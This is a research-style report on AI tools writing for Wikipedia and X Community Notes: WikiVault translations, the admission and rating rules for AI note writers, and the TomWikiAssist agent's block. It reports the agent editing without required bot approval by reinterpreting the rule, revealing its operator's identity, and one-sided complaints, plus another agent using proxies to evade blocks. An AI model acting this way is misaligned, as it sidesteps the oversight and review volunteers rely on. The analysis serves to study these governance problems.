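Korean Wikipedia already had a category for unreviewed translations, and volunteers had held events to repair them while the numbers were manageable. WikiVault increased the number of articles without adding reviewers. One editor said that people had expected problems reviewing machine translations, but not on this scale. Another cited 3,366 articles still in the category, though some may have come from other tools.

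In response, editors created a separate category for unreviewed WikiVault translations and formed a team to work through it. When the backlog persisted, they began discussing how quickly people could produce new articles. One editor, who valued the tool and feared others would propose banning AI altogether, suggested limiting how many translations each user could make per day and letting administrators restrict people who abused the tool. The change was easy to program, but editors first debated it on the Village Pump. On 23 February 2026, they introduced a daily limit on each user's requests to WikiVault.

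The study's data end on that day, so they can't show whether the limit reduced the backlog. Calculating the review workload gives some idea of what the limit would have to achieve.

### Twenty-five new articles a day

If all 3,366 unreviewed articles came from WikiVault and had built up evenly since its release, the backlog would have grown by about 11 a day, and reviewers would have been handling about 14 of each day's 25 articles. This is a rough guess, and if other tools produced some of the backlog, reviewers were keeping up better than that.

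The next table shows how the backlog would change if reviewers kept checking 14 articles a day and the limit reduced the number of new ones.

| New articles a day after the limit | Change in backlog per day | Time to clear 3,366 articles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | grows by 6 | never |
| 14 | none | never |
| 10 | shrinks by 4 | about 2 years and 4 months |
| 5 | shrinks by 9 | about a year |

Limiting production to the reviewers' capacity would leave the old backlog in place. To clear it within a year, editors would have to give up about four fifths of the new articles or find more reviewers.

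The daily limit also applies to each user, but the backlog depends on how many articles all users create. About 20 active users together create 25 articles a day, or little more than one each. If they all worked at the same pace, even a limit of two articles a day would change nothing. The limit helps only if a few people produce most of the articles. This is common on wikis, but the study does not measure it for WikiVault. The limit also counts requests to the tool, and an editor who translates a long article in parts may need several.

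The tool could instead tie production to review by blocking new translations for anyone with more than, for example, five unreviewed articles. Editors who published first and reviewed later would soon have to catch up before translating more. Some people might then mark articles as reviewed without reading them, so someone else would need to check a sample.

Suppose each draft contains 20 errors, one of which changes the meaning, in line with OKA's 5%. The 25 articles produced each day would then contain 25 of these serious errors. If reviewers check 14 articles and catch 80% of the serious errors in them, about 3 remain in those articles and 11 in the others, for a total of 14. Checking all 25 articles equally well would leave 5. Most of the remaining errors would be in articles that nobody had checked, so checking more articles would help more than checking the same 14 more carefully.

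### English Wikipedia's choices in Korean

An accurate translation can still be a poor Korean article. For example, English Wikipedia accepts a sourced statement that an athlete is "one of the world's best", but one interviewee thought such praise conflicted with Korean Wikipedia's understanding of neutrality. Where English Wikipedia used Russian-derived spellings for the names of people from Central Asia, the same editor changed them to match Uzbek and other local languages. Another editor added background that writers of English articles assume their readers know.

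With WikiVault, editors could easily import these choices along with the facts. One interviewee had begun to see more editors treating English Wikipedia's fact boxes and article styles as the correct ones. Telling a language model to "follow the neutrality policy" would not solve this, because the two communities interpret the policy differently. The prompt would have to include Korean Wikipedia's interpretation.

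A more basic problem is that some translators trusted English Wikipedia's editors to have checked the sources, partly because some books and documents are hard to get in Korea. If an English article gives a population that differs from the census table it cites, the translation repeats the wrong figure and the footnote. The Korean article then fails verification even though the translation is accurate, and a reviewer who compares only the two articles would approve it.

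Some editors feared that Korean Wikipedia would become a copy of the English edition. The community organised an event to write about local subjects, and one editor travelled to the cities of Gongju and Buyeo to collect photographs and material. Another noticed that articles increasingly needed something distinctive to Korean Wikipedia to earn "featured" status, the site's highest quality rating.

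So far, the edit logs don't show translation crowding out local work. The amount of text people added to articles without an English counterpart stayed fairly stable after WikiVault's release. But only 55 people used the tool, and the balance could change if many more did.

### Legitimacy, limitations and legibility

The researchers credit three conditions with helping the community learn from the tool and change the rules. They call them legitimacy, limitations and legibility.

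WikiVault had legitimacy because a community member built it for a job that Korean editors wanted done. The Wikimedia Foundation's Simple Article Summaries came from outside the volunteer community, which may partly explain their hostile reception. Another difference is that WikiVault's users could read its output before it reached readers.

The limits on use worked less well. The activation hurdle kept the number of users small, but the original design didn't stop those users from publishing more than the community could review. A staged deployment would have limited the number of articles as well as the number of users, perhaps to five articles a day across the whole site, and raised that limit only while reviewers kept up.

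The tag made the tool's use legible, meaning that other editors could see where and how much people were using it. Without the tag, editors would have found it much harder to list unreviewed WikiVault articles or to use actual numbers when arguing about a limit. Users could technically bypass the tag, however, so the list may have been incomplete.

These conditions helped the community notice a problem and respond to it, but they don't establish that the tool was worth having, and the researchers leave that question open. All ten interviewees had used WikiVault, and most were experienced, so the results barely reflect the views of people who avoided it. Ted Yoo, the developer, is also one of the study's authors, which is a reason for some caution about the interviews, though anyone can check the edit counts against Korean Wikipedia's public records.

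### Applying the lessons to agents

The backlog is the part of this case most relevant to agents. An agent that publishes translations by itself puts the same unread text on the wiki as a person who publishes them without reading them. Fifty-five people with jobs and other interests were enough to outpace the reviewers. WikiVault's documentation mentions a quick mode that apparently translates a text of any length within three seconds, so an agent using it could match a day of the community's output in a few minutes.

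A daily limit for agents would need to differ from Korean Wikipedia's. People rarely run several accounts, but one operator can easily start ten agents, each with its own allowance. The limit should therefore apply to each operator, or to all agents on the site together, and should count added text as well as edits.

Tags are also useful for agents, as long as software outside the model adds them. An agent that is only told to label its edits may fail to do so, and one that controls a browser can save text through the ordinary edit window, which adds no tag. Giving each agent its own account would make even those edits traceable. A tag shows only where the text came from, so reviewers also need something like the Korean category to show which edits haven't been checked.

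The study is weaker evidence of how good an agent's translations would be, because WikiVault's users chose each article themselves and could avoid subjects they didn't understand. Most had also learned Korean Wikipedia's conventions over years of manual editing. The exception for translation in English Wikipedia's 2026 rule on language models also depends on a person who can judge the result.

The researchers worry about where experienced editors will come from if tools replace the work through which editors learn. A beginner who translates an article by hand learns which templates exist, which sources other editors reject and how they want names spelled. If an agent does the translation, the community gets the article sooner, but in a few years it may have fewer people who can tell whether a translation is any good.

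## AI note writers on X's Community Notes

In the Community Notes programme on X (formerly Twitter), AI agents write short corrections to people's posts. Readers see a correction only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This requires much wider agreement than WikiVault, where one person, who may not have read the translation, decides whether to publish it.

When the programme began in 2021, only volunteers wrote notes. Suppose a post claims that a town has lost half its population since 2010. A volunteer can propose a note with the census figures, and other volunteers rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". According to X's developer documentation, a note can have up to 280 characters and must include a link to a source. The general public sees the note only after it passes a statistical test based on the ratings.

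X announced in July 2025 that anyone could build an AI writer for Community Notes. Analytics India Magazine reported at the launch that these writers can propose notes but not rate them.

### Earning the right to submit notes

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work on the programme, describe the rules as of June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. An operator registers an X account that has a verified phone number and email address and does not already belong to a Community Notes contributor. The writer then practises on real posts, but its notes stay hidden and receive no ratings. X's quickstart guide for developers still requires this test mode for every request, which is presumably out of date because X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025.

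To leave test mode, a writer must pass three automatic checks on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must label at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small model trained on past ratings, to predict whether people will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that raters have found helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

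A writer can therefore pass with two dead links, one abusive note and 15 notes that score worse than 95% of helpful ones. None of the checks compares the note with the page it links to, so a note that gives the wrong population but has a working link to the census could pass. Of the 65 accounts that started, 13 submitted fewer than 50 notes, and only 5 of the other 52 failed the evaluation.

An admitted writer gets a daily limit that depends on its hit rate:

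(helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

Suppose raters found 18 of an AI writer's last 100 notes helpful and 3 unhelpful, and the other 79 have no verdict yet. The writer's hit rate is (18 − 3) / 100, or 15%.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

By a similar measure, human writers average about 1.4%, which would allow an AI writer about five notes a day. The limit also can't exceed five times the writer's recent daily average, so a writer can't suddenly submit more notes than raters can handle. If raters find three of the writer's last five decided notes unhelpful, the limit drops to five a day. If they reject eight of the last ten, it drops to two, but the published rule never reduces it to zero.

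Good results also give a writer access to more posts. A new writer receives only the posts that several users have asked Community Notes to check, which number about 428 a day. To receive the largest feed, about 24,000 posts a day, it needs at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones over the last 90 days.

This is staged deployment run almost entirely by software. On Wikipedia, people review a bot's trial edits once and then approve it. X keeps adjusting the limit based on ratings, so if an operator switches to a worse model, the limit should fall even if nobody notices the switch. But it falls only if raters dislike the new notes.

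### The publication test

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain the formula at the core of the test. The software codes "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean, and i_u is higher for raters who are generous to all notes. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n describe the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the note suits the rater's views. The remaining term, i_n, measures how helpful raters find the note after the formula accounts for their viewpoints. X shows a note when i_n passes a threshold.

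The software estimates these numbers from all past ratings. In a simplified example, μ is 0.5, every i_u is 0, and the threshold is 0.3. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint factor of −1 and right-leaning raters have +1.

| | Left-leaning ratings | Right-leaning ratings | f_n | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note liked by one side | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| Note liked by both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

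For the first note, the formula gives 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for left-leaning raters and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for right-leaning raters. The viewpoint factors explain all of the difference, so i_n is 0. It would still be 0 if 90 left-leaning raters liked the note and 10 right-leaning raters disliked it, even though 90% of the ratings would be positive.

The software also pulls i_n towards zero, and this has more effect when a note has few ratings. With equal numbers of raters on each side, a simple version is

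i_n = (sum of r − 0.5 over all ratings) / (n + 5)

where n is the number of ratings and the 5 is an invented penalty. If everyone rates a note helpful, i_n is 0.27 after six ratings and 0.33 after ten, so the note passes only with the larger number. In practice, notes need at least about ten ratings to be shown, according to Miller and colleagues.

### The 2025 proposal and its risks

Li and colleagues, several of whom work for X, proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. They argued that readers' trust in Community Notes depends more on who evaluates the notes than on who drafts them. They also proposed using the ratings to train models. One model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft and calculate its expected helpfulness score (i_n), which would serve as the reward for the model that writes notes.

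They named four risks. A writer trained this way might learn to write persuasive but false notes. Volunteers might lose interest if machines wrote most of the notes. The notes might become bland and alike, because inoffensive wording passes the test most easily. A large volume of notes might overwhelm the raters.

Some proposed remedies would help raters directly. For example, one model could criticize a note's sources and logic while another defended them, so that the rater could judge the arguments instead of checking the note from scratch. Software could also group near-identical notes so that people need to rate only a few distinct ones.

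### Independent studies of the notes

In autumn 2025, eight bots wrote between 5% and 10% of visible notes each day, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). The news site Indicator calculated that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

Two studies compared AI notes with human ones and reached different results. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank, analysed 31,464 AI notes and about 392,000 human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Haiwen Li, the first author, had also led the 2025 proposal, but ordinary contributors rated the notes, and their ratings are public.

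| | R Street, AI | R Street, human | Li and Bakker, AI | Li and Bakker, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes shown to readers | 18.0% | 8.9% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes judged unhelpful | 2.3% | 4.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The R Street comparison probably favours the AI writers because the two groups wrote about different posts. AI writers received posts that users had flagged, while volunteers could write about anything, including obscure spam that few raters would see.

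Li and Bakker avoided most of this problem, but their AI writer could not start until enough users had flagged a post. Where both kinds of note existed, 66% of the human notes came first. The human notes received a median of 51 ratings and the AI notes 22, which lowered the AI notes' scores. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. The difference in how many notes would have been shown was not statistically significant.

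When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the person rated the AI note higher in 54.4% of the remaining comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. Overall, raters judged this AI writer to be about as good as the volunteers or slightly better.

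R Street found that AI notes took about as long as human notes to get a verdict, with a median of 6.0 hours after submission compared with 6.3. An AI writer with the maximum limit could submit about 125 more notes in that time, so even an automatic limit adjusts with some delay.

### X's own writer

X also runs its own agent, the Community Writer, which follows the same admission rules and limits as other AI writers, according to Miller and colleagues. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, and its notes received 22% of the ratings. It was first on 60% of the posts where it and someone else both proposed a note, not counting notes that their writers deleted. Unlike Li and Bakker's writer in its trial, it used the largest feed, where posts arrive sooner.

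The Community Writer filters out many posts and drafts before people rate its notes. One model predicts which posts could get a helpful note. Two versions of the language model Grok research those posts and write drafts, and other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. The figures for the largest feed over 28 days show how much this filtering removes.

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Received | 682,889 |
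| Selected for writing | 116,649 |
| With a draft note | 76,787 |
| With a submitted note | 8,981 |
| With a note shown to readers | 946 |

After submission, another program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it could remove a true note whose first raters happened to be hostile.

X benefits from favourable figures about its own writer, and Miller and colleagues did not control for AI writers working on different posts. But they released the writer's code, and outsiders can check much of the rest against the public data.

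### Errors that raters caught

CJR found many AI notes that were wrong or lacked important context. One bot wrote that an incident in September 2025 had happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended in January 2021, and another called him a "private citizen" during his second term. Raters stopped both notes.

A more common complaint was that a note wasn't needed. Raters gave this reason in 50.6% of the "not helpful" ratings that R Street examined for AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. In one case, an AI writer correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. A wiki agent could make a similar mistake by adding a well-sourced fact that doesn't belong in the article.

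### Tone, relevance and truth

The publication test is good at stopping one-sided notes. But its formula doesn't measure whether a note is true, so it stops a false note only if enough raters notice the error or dislike the note for some other reason.

Raters can judge tone and relevance from the post and the note alone, but to judge truth they usually have to open the source. The reasons raters gave when rating Li and Bakker's notes fit this concern. They praised the AI notes more often than the human notes for good sources and unbiased language, but marked both as incorrect at about the same rate. Better sources make a note easier to check, but they can also make a false note more convincing to someone who sees a link to Reuters and doesn't open it.

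In the simplified example, suppose 100 people rate a false but neutral-sounding note, 50 from each side. If 18 of them open the source, find the error and rate the note unhelpful, while the other 82 rate it helpful, i_n is (41 − 9) / 105 ≈ 0.305. X would still show the note, though one more careful rater would be enough to stop it. Political diversity doesn't help much, because people on both sides can skip the source for the same reason.

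Training AI note writers on ratings may make their false notes more persuasive. One of the Grok models in the Community Writer learned from what people had found helpful, which is close to what Li and colleagues proposed and warned about. X has some protection, since another model compares images and video in a post with screenshots of the note's sources. But R Street, Li and Bakker, and Miller and colleagues all measured how people rated the notes, so their results can't show whether the training has made false notes more persuasive. A 2024 study, which Miller and colleagues cite, found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. It predates AI writers, so someone would have to repeat it with their notes to find out how accurate they are.

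### The supply of raters and writers

Raters were already short of time. In R Street's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes still needed more ratings, though some of these had many ratings, all from one side. AI notes received about 304 ratings for each note shown, compared with 908 for human notes, so rating them was more efficient. Some of that advantage probably comes from AI writers choosing posts on which people can agree. Raters also spent an estimated 6,900 hours on ratings of AI notes that ended in "not needed".

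X has tried asking volunteers to improve AI drafts as well as rate them. In Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026, Grok writes a draft and revises it using volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Suggestions improved the notes, especially when they challenged the main claim, which suggests that some contributors do check the facts. But X showed these notes less often than those written by people or AI alone, partly because too few volunteers took part.

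It is less clear whether AI writers are driving volunteers away. R Street found that people kept proposing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month through March 2026. Indicator reported an 8.4% fall in monthly active authors in 2025, but AI writers were present for only the last four months.

The number of human notes shown to readers probably fell by more than a tenth between September 2025 and September 2026, although Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. They report that the total number of notes shown each day rose by 86% over that period. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them, as it had in June, all other writers together produced about 89 notes for every 100 shown a year earlier (186 × 0.48 ≈ 89), and some of those 89 also came from AI. This estimate is rough, and it doesn't mean that volunteers had stopped writing, because an AI writer may have reached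 the post first.

In June, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no note from a person. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That is plausible, but volunteers could also have become discouraged. A survey of people who stopped writing notes could help separate the two explanations.

Another risk is that a few accounts write a large share of the notes. A volunteer who misunderstands a statistic may write a handful of wrong notes, but a model that makes the same mistake can repeat it on hundreds of posts, in notes that may all sound neutral to both sides.

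### Notes and shared articles

A bad note is easier to contain than a bad edit to an encyclopedia article. The note makes a short point about one post without changing it, so X can hide the note and leave readers with the original post. A false sentence in a Wikipedia article is harder to undo once editors have built on it or translators have copied it into other languages.

An unrated note also does less harm than an unreviewed edit, because the public can't see the note. Long queues delay good notes, whereas the backlog on Korean Wikipedia could leave bad edits visible to readers.

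Hiding unapproved notes from the public doesn't fully contain them. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note claiming that a news clip of a Boston protest was from 2017. The clip was new, and raters never approved the note, but contributors could see it. After screenshots spread, Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, CJR reported. Errors can also pass from Wikipedia to X. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited English Wikipedia in 7.2% of its notes, so a false sentence there could become the source for a correction.

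A wiki could require several ratings before it published an agent's edit, but this would take much more work than having one person approve each edit. If each edit needed ten ratings, the dead-link agent's 50 edits a day would require 500. R Street assumes that rating a note takes 1.5 minutes, and at that speed volunteers would spend 12.5 hours a day on a single agent. Longer edits would take more time, because a rater would have to read the surrounding article as well as the source.

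## TomWikiAssist: an agent free to choose its own edits

X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit and which posts it may write about. In early March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist edited English Wikipedia without such limits. Its operator had told it to work on whatever it found interesting, and it wrote several new articles before volunteers blocked it. It was the first account calling itself an AI agent that editors had blocked, according to *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026), a news column in Wikipedia's community newspaper.

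The agent ran on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, connected to software that let it act without a person directing each step. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI-based software for financial modelling.

### From the first edits to the block

Sources differ on when the agent started editing. The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) date its first edits to the first week of March, while the agent later claimed on its blog to have edited for "weeks" before the block. A user account opened in late February would roughly fit both.

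Most of its known work concerned AI safety and long-term forecasting. It wrote articles on Constitutional AI (a way of training a model with written principles), scalable oversight (research into how people can supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check) and Long Bets, a site for predictions about the distant future. Al Jazeera's *روبوت يحرر الموسوعة.. صدمة ويكيبيديا تكشف مستقبل المعرفة*, an Arabic summary of the journalist Bill Adair's interview with Jacobs, reports that it also created an article on holonic manufacturing, which organises a factory as semi-independent units.

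Volunteers accepted some of the changes at first. On 6 March, patrollers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated. An editor, SecretSpectre, contacted the account, and the agent replied that it was an AI. It also admitted it had not applied for bot approval, and added a notice to its user page saying an AI agent operated the account. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

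The block probably happened between 6 and 8 March, though The Wikipedian does not give the exact day. A few days after blocking the account, Lebleu asked on its talk page, which blocked users can normally still edit, what the agent had been for. The agent answered about a day later, a dispute followed, and an administrator removed its access to the talk page too. *The Interrogation*, a post on the agent's blog dated 12 March, already describes the loss of access (Tom, 2026), so Lebleu must have asked by about 11 March.

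Lebleu blocked the account under the existing requirement for bots to have approval, about two weeks before English Wikipedia adopted its new rule on language models on 20 March. Much of the press coverage appeared at the end of the month and can give a different impression. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), published on 1 April, reports that Wikipedia "just had to ban" the agent.

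The number of edits is less clear. The Wikipedian's account, the fullest of the case, mentions "several" new articles but gives no total. Four of these articles are known by name, and the agent also edited existing pages. The agent's blog describes this as editing "at scale", which does not establish a number.

### The complaint and the blog posts

Lebleu also asked whether Jacobs had told the agent to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to itself. The agent answered that Jacobs had set a general direction and it had chosen the articles. Nobody had reviewed the edits before they went live. Bluerasberry and colleagues report that the agent also argued that an AI agent is more than a bot and should be able to edit outside the bot policy. This argument is weak because the policy depends on whether a person is making the decisions, and no person was.

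In its answers, the agent gave its operator's full name, apparently without being asked. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing the identity of its users, but editors had no obvious way to apply this rule. They could not tell who was responsible for publishing the name or whether it was correct, and an agent could just as easily name a stranger.

One editor asked for Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, and the agent declined. It then posted a complaint about "conduct concerns" on its talk page, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. The agent objected that an editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and treated the requests for Jacobs's identity as an attack on a private person. Editors had also tried to stop the agent with text meant to trigger a safety feature in its model, and the agent called this harassment. The block kept it from posting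 on the noticeboard for such disputes, so it asked an uninvolved editor to file the complaint there. An administrator then removed the agent's talk-page access.

In its post of 12 March, the agent called the block fair but portrayed the questions about Jacobs as hostile. The Wikipedian points out that the post left out the complaint. The agent also posted about the dispute on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

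### How much the agent did by itself

The complaint and the blog posts attracted the most press attention because they looked like an AI protesting against its treatment. But Jacobs said that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), so the posts are poor evidence that it would have protested without him. It is also unclear how the complaint came about. Some editors wondered whether the whole account was a hoax. Bluerasberry and colleagues thought that a person probably controlled it, though they added that anyone could now easily and cheaply set up an agent to edit without further help.

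The evidence that the agent chose its own articles is somewhat better, because the claim appears both in Jacobs's account and on the agent's blog. But these sources are not independent, since Jacobs runs the agent that writes the blog. The agent's prompts and outputs from early March would be much stronger evidence.

The same caution applies to the most interesting post, *What the CrabbyRathbun Post Missed*, dated 13 March. Tom (2026) wrote there that it had known a bot account needed approval before editing autonomously. Approval was slow, so it decided that an ordinary user account was different from a bot account, which allowed it to continue. Tom called this motivated reasoning and recommended distrusting any reading of a rule that conveniently removes an obstacle.

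If this is what happened, it shows a weakness of in-prompt policy that the tests of neutrality and customer service did not cover. A model can have the correct rule and still find a plausible reading under which the rule doesn't apply. But the model wrote this explanation after the block, and a language model can write a convincing account of reasoning that never took place. The recommended remedy has the same weakness, because the model would have to decide for itself when an interpretation was too convenient. A program that saved an edit only after the operator entered an approval number would not depend on the model's interpretation.

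In February, after another agent had published an attack on a programmer who rejected its code, a post on the blog discussed safeguards against similar behaviour, including human review before significant actions. Yet nobody reviewed TomWikiAssist's new encyclopedia articles before it published them.

### The guardrails it had and lacked

Disclosure was one of TomWikiAssist's two guardrails. Jacobs considered it the most ethical course because hiding what the account was would have deceived the editors. Anyone who looked at the user page could see from the notice there that an agent was responsible. But according to The Wikipedian, the agent added the notice only after patrollers had flagged its writing, so it didn't help them find the earlier edits. Software that tagged every edit would have identified the agent's work from the first edit.

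The other guardrail was an automatic check of citations, which the agent claimed to run on all its sources.

TomWikiAssist had no bounded task. An instruction as broad as "Write what you find interesting" would have made the agent almost impossible to approve, because reviewers could learn little from a trial of articles on AI safety about the quality of its articles on factories or whatever subject it chose next.

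Jacobs stopped following the agent closely after it had edited a few articles, according to ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), which summarises the interviews in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. This was a very short staged deployment, with no stated test for moving to the next stage. Even if he had carefully checked five edits and found no mistakes, the agent's true error rate could still have been as high as 45%, by the reasoning used earlier for clean trials (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45).

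### Why a real source may not support the sentence

According to IBTimes UK, the agent claimed to verify its citations with services such as arXiv, an online collection of research papers, and Crossref, a register of scholarly publications. In a typical check, a program sends a paper's identifier to the service and gets back the title, authors and date. If the service has no record of the paper, or the details don't match the footnote, the reference may be invented.

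This check is useful because language models have sometimes made up entire lists of sources. But the record contains little about what the paper found. Suppose an article on scalable oversight states, "An AI assistant helped people find 60% of the errors in long reports." The footnote cites a real paper, but in that paper people found 60% of the errors in short reports and only 35% in long ones.

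| Question about this invented example | Can a program answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the paper exist? | Yes, by looking up its identifier |
| Do the title, authors and year match the footnote? | Yes, by comparing them with the record |
| Does the paper contain the figure 60%? | Yes, but only if it can get the full text |
| Does the 60% refer to long reports? | Not reliably, because this requires understanding the passage |
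| Is the paper a suitable source for this article? | No, editors have to judge this |

The false sentence passes the first three tests. Even a program that searched the full text for "60%" would find the figure and report success. Whether the source is suitable is a separate problem, since arXiv hosts papers that no journal has reviewed.

A lookup is even less useful when an agent rewrites a sentence that already has a footnote. ForkLog notes that language models can go beyond their instructions and change text so that it contradicts the cited source. If "may reduce errors" becomes "reduces errors", the footnote stays the same, so the lookup returns the same record as before.

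The check could also make human review worse, because a patroller who opens two footnotes and finds two real papers may assume the rest of the article is sound. In *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, a 2024 article, Lebleu recommended the more demanding test of verifying whether the text matches its sources, which Lebleu said should be possible in theory. Another volunteer quoted there thought a lot of AI-generated text undoubtedly got past the volunteers.

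An operator could make this test easier by requiring the agent to quote the passage that supports each new sentence. A program would confirm that the passage appears in the source, and a reviewer would compare it with the sentence. In the example, the passage would either mention short reports, which would expose the mistake, or fail to mention long ones, which should prompt the reviewer to look further. The agent could still choose a misleading passage, but the reviewer could compare two sentences instead of searching a whole paper.

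### What editors found wrong with the articles

Editors objected mainly that a language model had written the articles and that nobody had approved the bot. They seem to have published little about factual errors in the agent's work. The Wikipedian describes the article on Long Bets as a competent summary, formatted well enough to pass a casual review but not an expert's. Editors could object to it without finding a false sentence, because a guideline already prohibited using language models to write new articles from scratch. They later replaced the article with a redirect to another page.

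Jacobs himself found some of the articles quite strange, but the blog called the edits "cited and accurate" and complained that editors had barely discussed them. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* also described the articles as well-sourced. Real citations can justify calling an article well-sourced, but they don't establish that its sentences are true.

The case therefore provides no error rate for the agent. If the four known articles had 20 citations each, and a volunteer needed five minutes to compare each citation with its source, checking them all would take nearly seven hours. Editors had little reason to spend that long on articles that broke the rules anyway.

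A reviewer would also have needed to check the article's neutrality, because an agent built on an Anthropic model was writing about Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed. The reviewer would want to know about that connection, as they would if an employee had written about their own company, though it doesn't show that the article was slanted.

### Jacobs and the editors

Jacobs told 404 Media that Wikipedia was missing important things and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding them, although he worried that it would make mistakes. He also argued in the interview with Adair that agents could help people who struggle with Wikipedia's formatting and citations to contribute. WikiVault gives this some support, since one newcomer thought he might have given up without it.

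He called the editors' response an "overreaction". He could accept that they wanted to block the agent, but objected to their attempts to manipulate it and to find out who he was. According to the blog, he would have let the agent edit without approval, because he thinks Wikipedia should judge accounts by the quality of their edits.

That principle is difficult to apply because somebody has to read the edits to judge them. Jacobs had largely stopped reading them, which left the work to volunteers who had not agreed to it. A supervised trial would have kept the work manageable.

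Jacobs's objection to the search for his identity is stronger, because editors needed someone to answer for the account but didn't need a LinkedIn profile. An approved bot has an operator who answers for it and can do so under a username. Jacobs had skipped approval, so the editors had only the agent to ask.

Jacobs accepted full responsibility for the agent's mistakes when he spoke to Adair. He partly regretted the experience because it left some editors feeling confused or threatened. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as surprised by "how upset some people got". He expects agents like his to become common and wants editors to find more constructive ways to deal with them. He also warned that other operators may have worse intentions.

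The editors agreed with him on that last point. Lebleu thought they had been lucky that the agent operated openly, since other agents have a reason to hide what they are if disclosure gets them blocked. Another editor, Benedikt Kristinsson, said that volunteers had already proposed rules to address the threat from agents and language models, but that the community had rejected or greatly weakened them.

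### Agents that edit at a human pace

Editors had been discussing this threat since mid-February on the Village Pump, Wikipedia's general discussion page, in a thread titled "AI agents are coming - what's the current state of protection?" By the time The Wikipedian reported on it, more than 36 people had posted over 140 comments. Some commenters were calm, while one believed AI would destroy Wikipedia and had already begun to.

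The more practical concern was that rules written for fast, high-volume bots are little help in detecting an agent that works at human pace. Lebleu could enforce the approval requirement only after the account came under suspicion.

The Wikipedian reports that TomWikiAssist imitated the pace and volume of human editors, but Al Jazeera lists its speed and the number of articles it produced in a short time among the things that made editors suspicious. Both could be right, since several new articles in about a week is very little for a bot but a lot for a beginner who is still learning how to format a page.

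Lebleu was also worried about volume. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," he told Adair. Even at a human pace, an agent can produce a lot. One that edited every half hour would be slower than many volunteers at work, but would make 48 edits a day. A hundred such agents would make 4,800, or about 2% of the daily edits English Wikipedia received in January 2024, and each would stay far below the usual speed limit for bots.

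Editing at all hours could give an agent away, since people have to sleep, but an operator can easily schedule it to work only in the evenings. A lower rate limit would not help much either, because any limit that caught an agent making five edits a day would also catch ordinary volunteers.

Patrollers noticed TomWikiAssist's writing. Volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group founded in 2023, maintain a guide to the signs of AI-generated text. These signs work best on long passages, such as new articles. An agent that corrected one date or replaced one citation at a time would give patrollers very little prose to examine, and newer models may write differently from those the guide describes.

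One editor in the discussion thought it made no practical difference whether an account was an agent or a person pretending to be one. This is true for the immediate response, since patrollers have to check the same text and can block the account either way. But the difference matters for prevention, because a person pasting text from a chatbot can read a warning and stop, while an agent may not be set up to read its talk page.

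On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, on the Administrators' Noticeboard. The account was using a language model to edit a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It also used residential proxies, which route traffic through other people's home internet connections and make an account harder to trace or block by IP address. It stopped when editors confronted it, and an administrator blocked it. Unlike TomWikiAssist, it never identified itself as an agent, and a person using a chatbot could have made the same edits.

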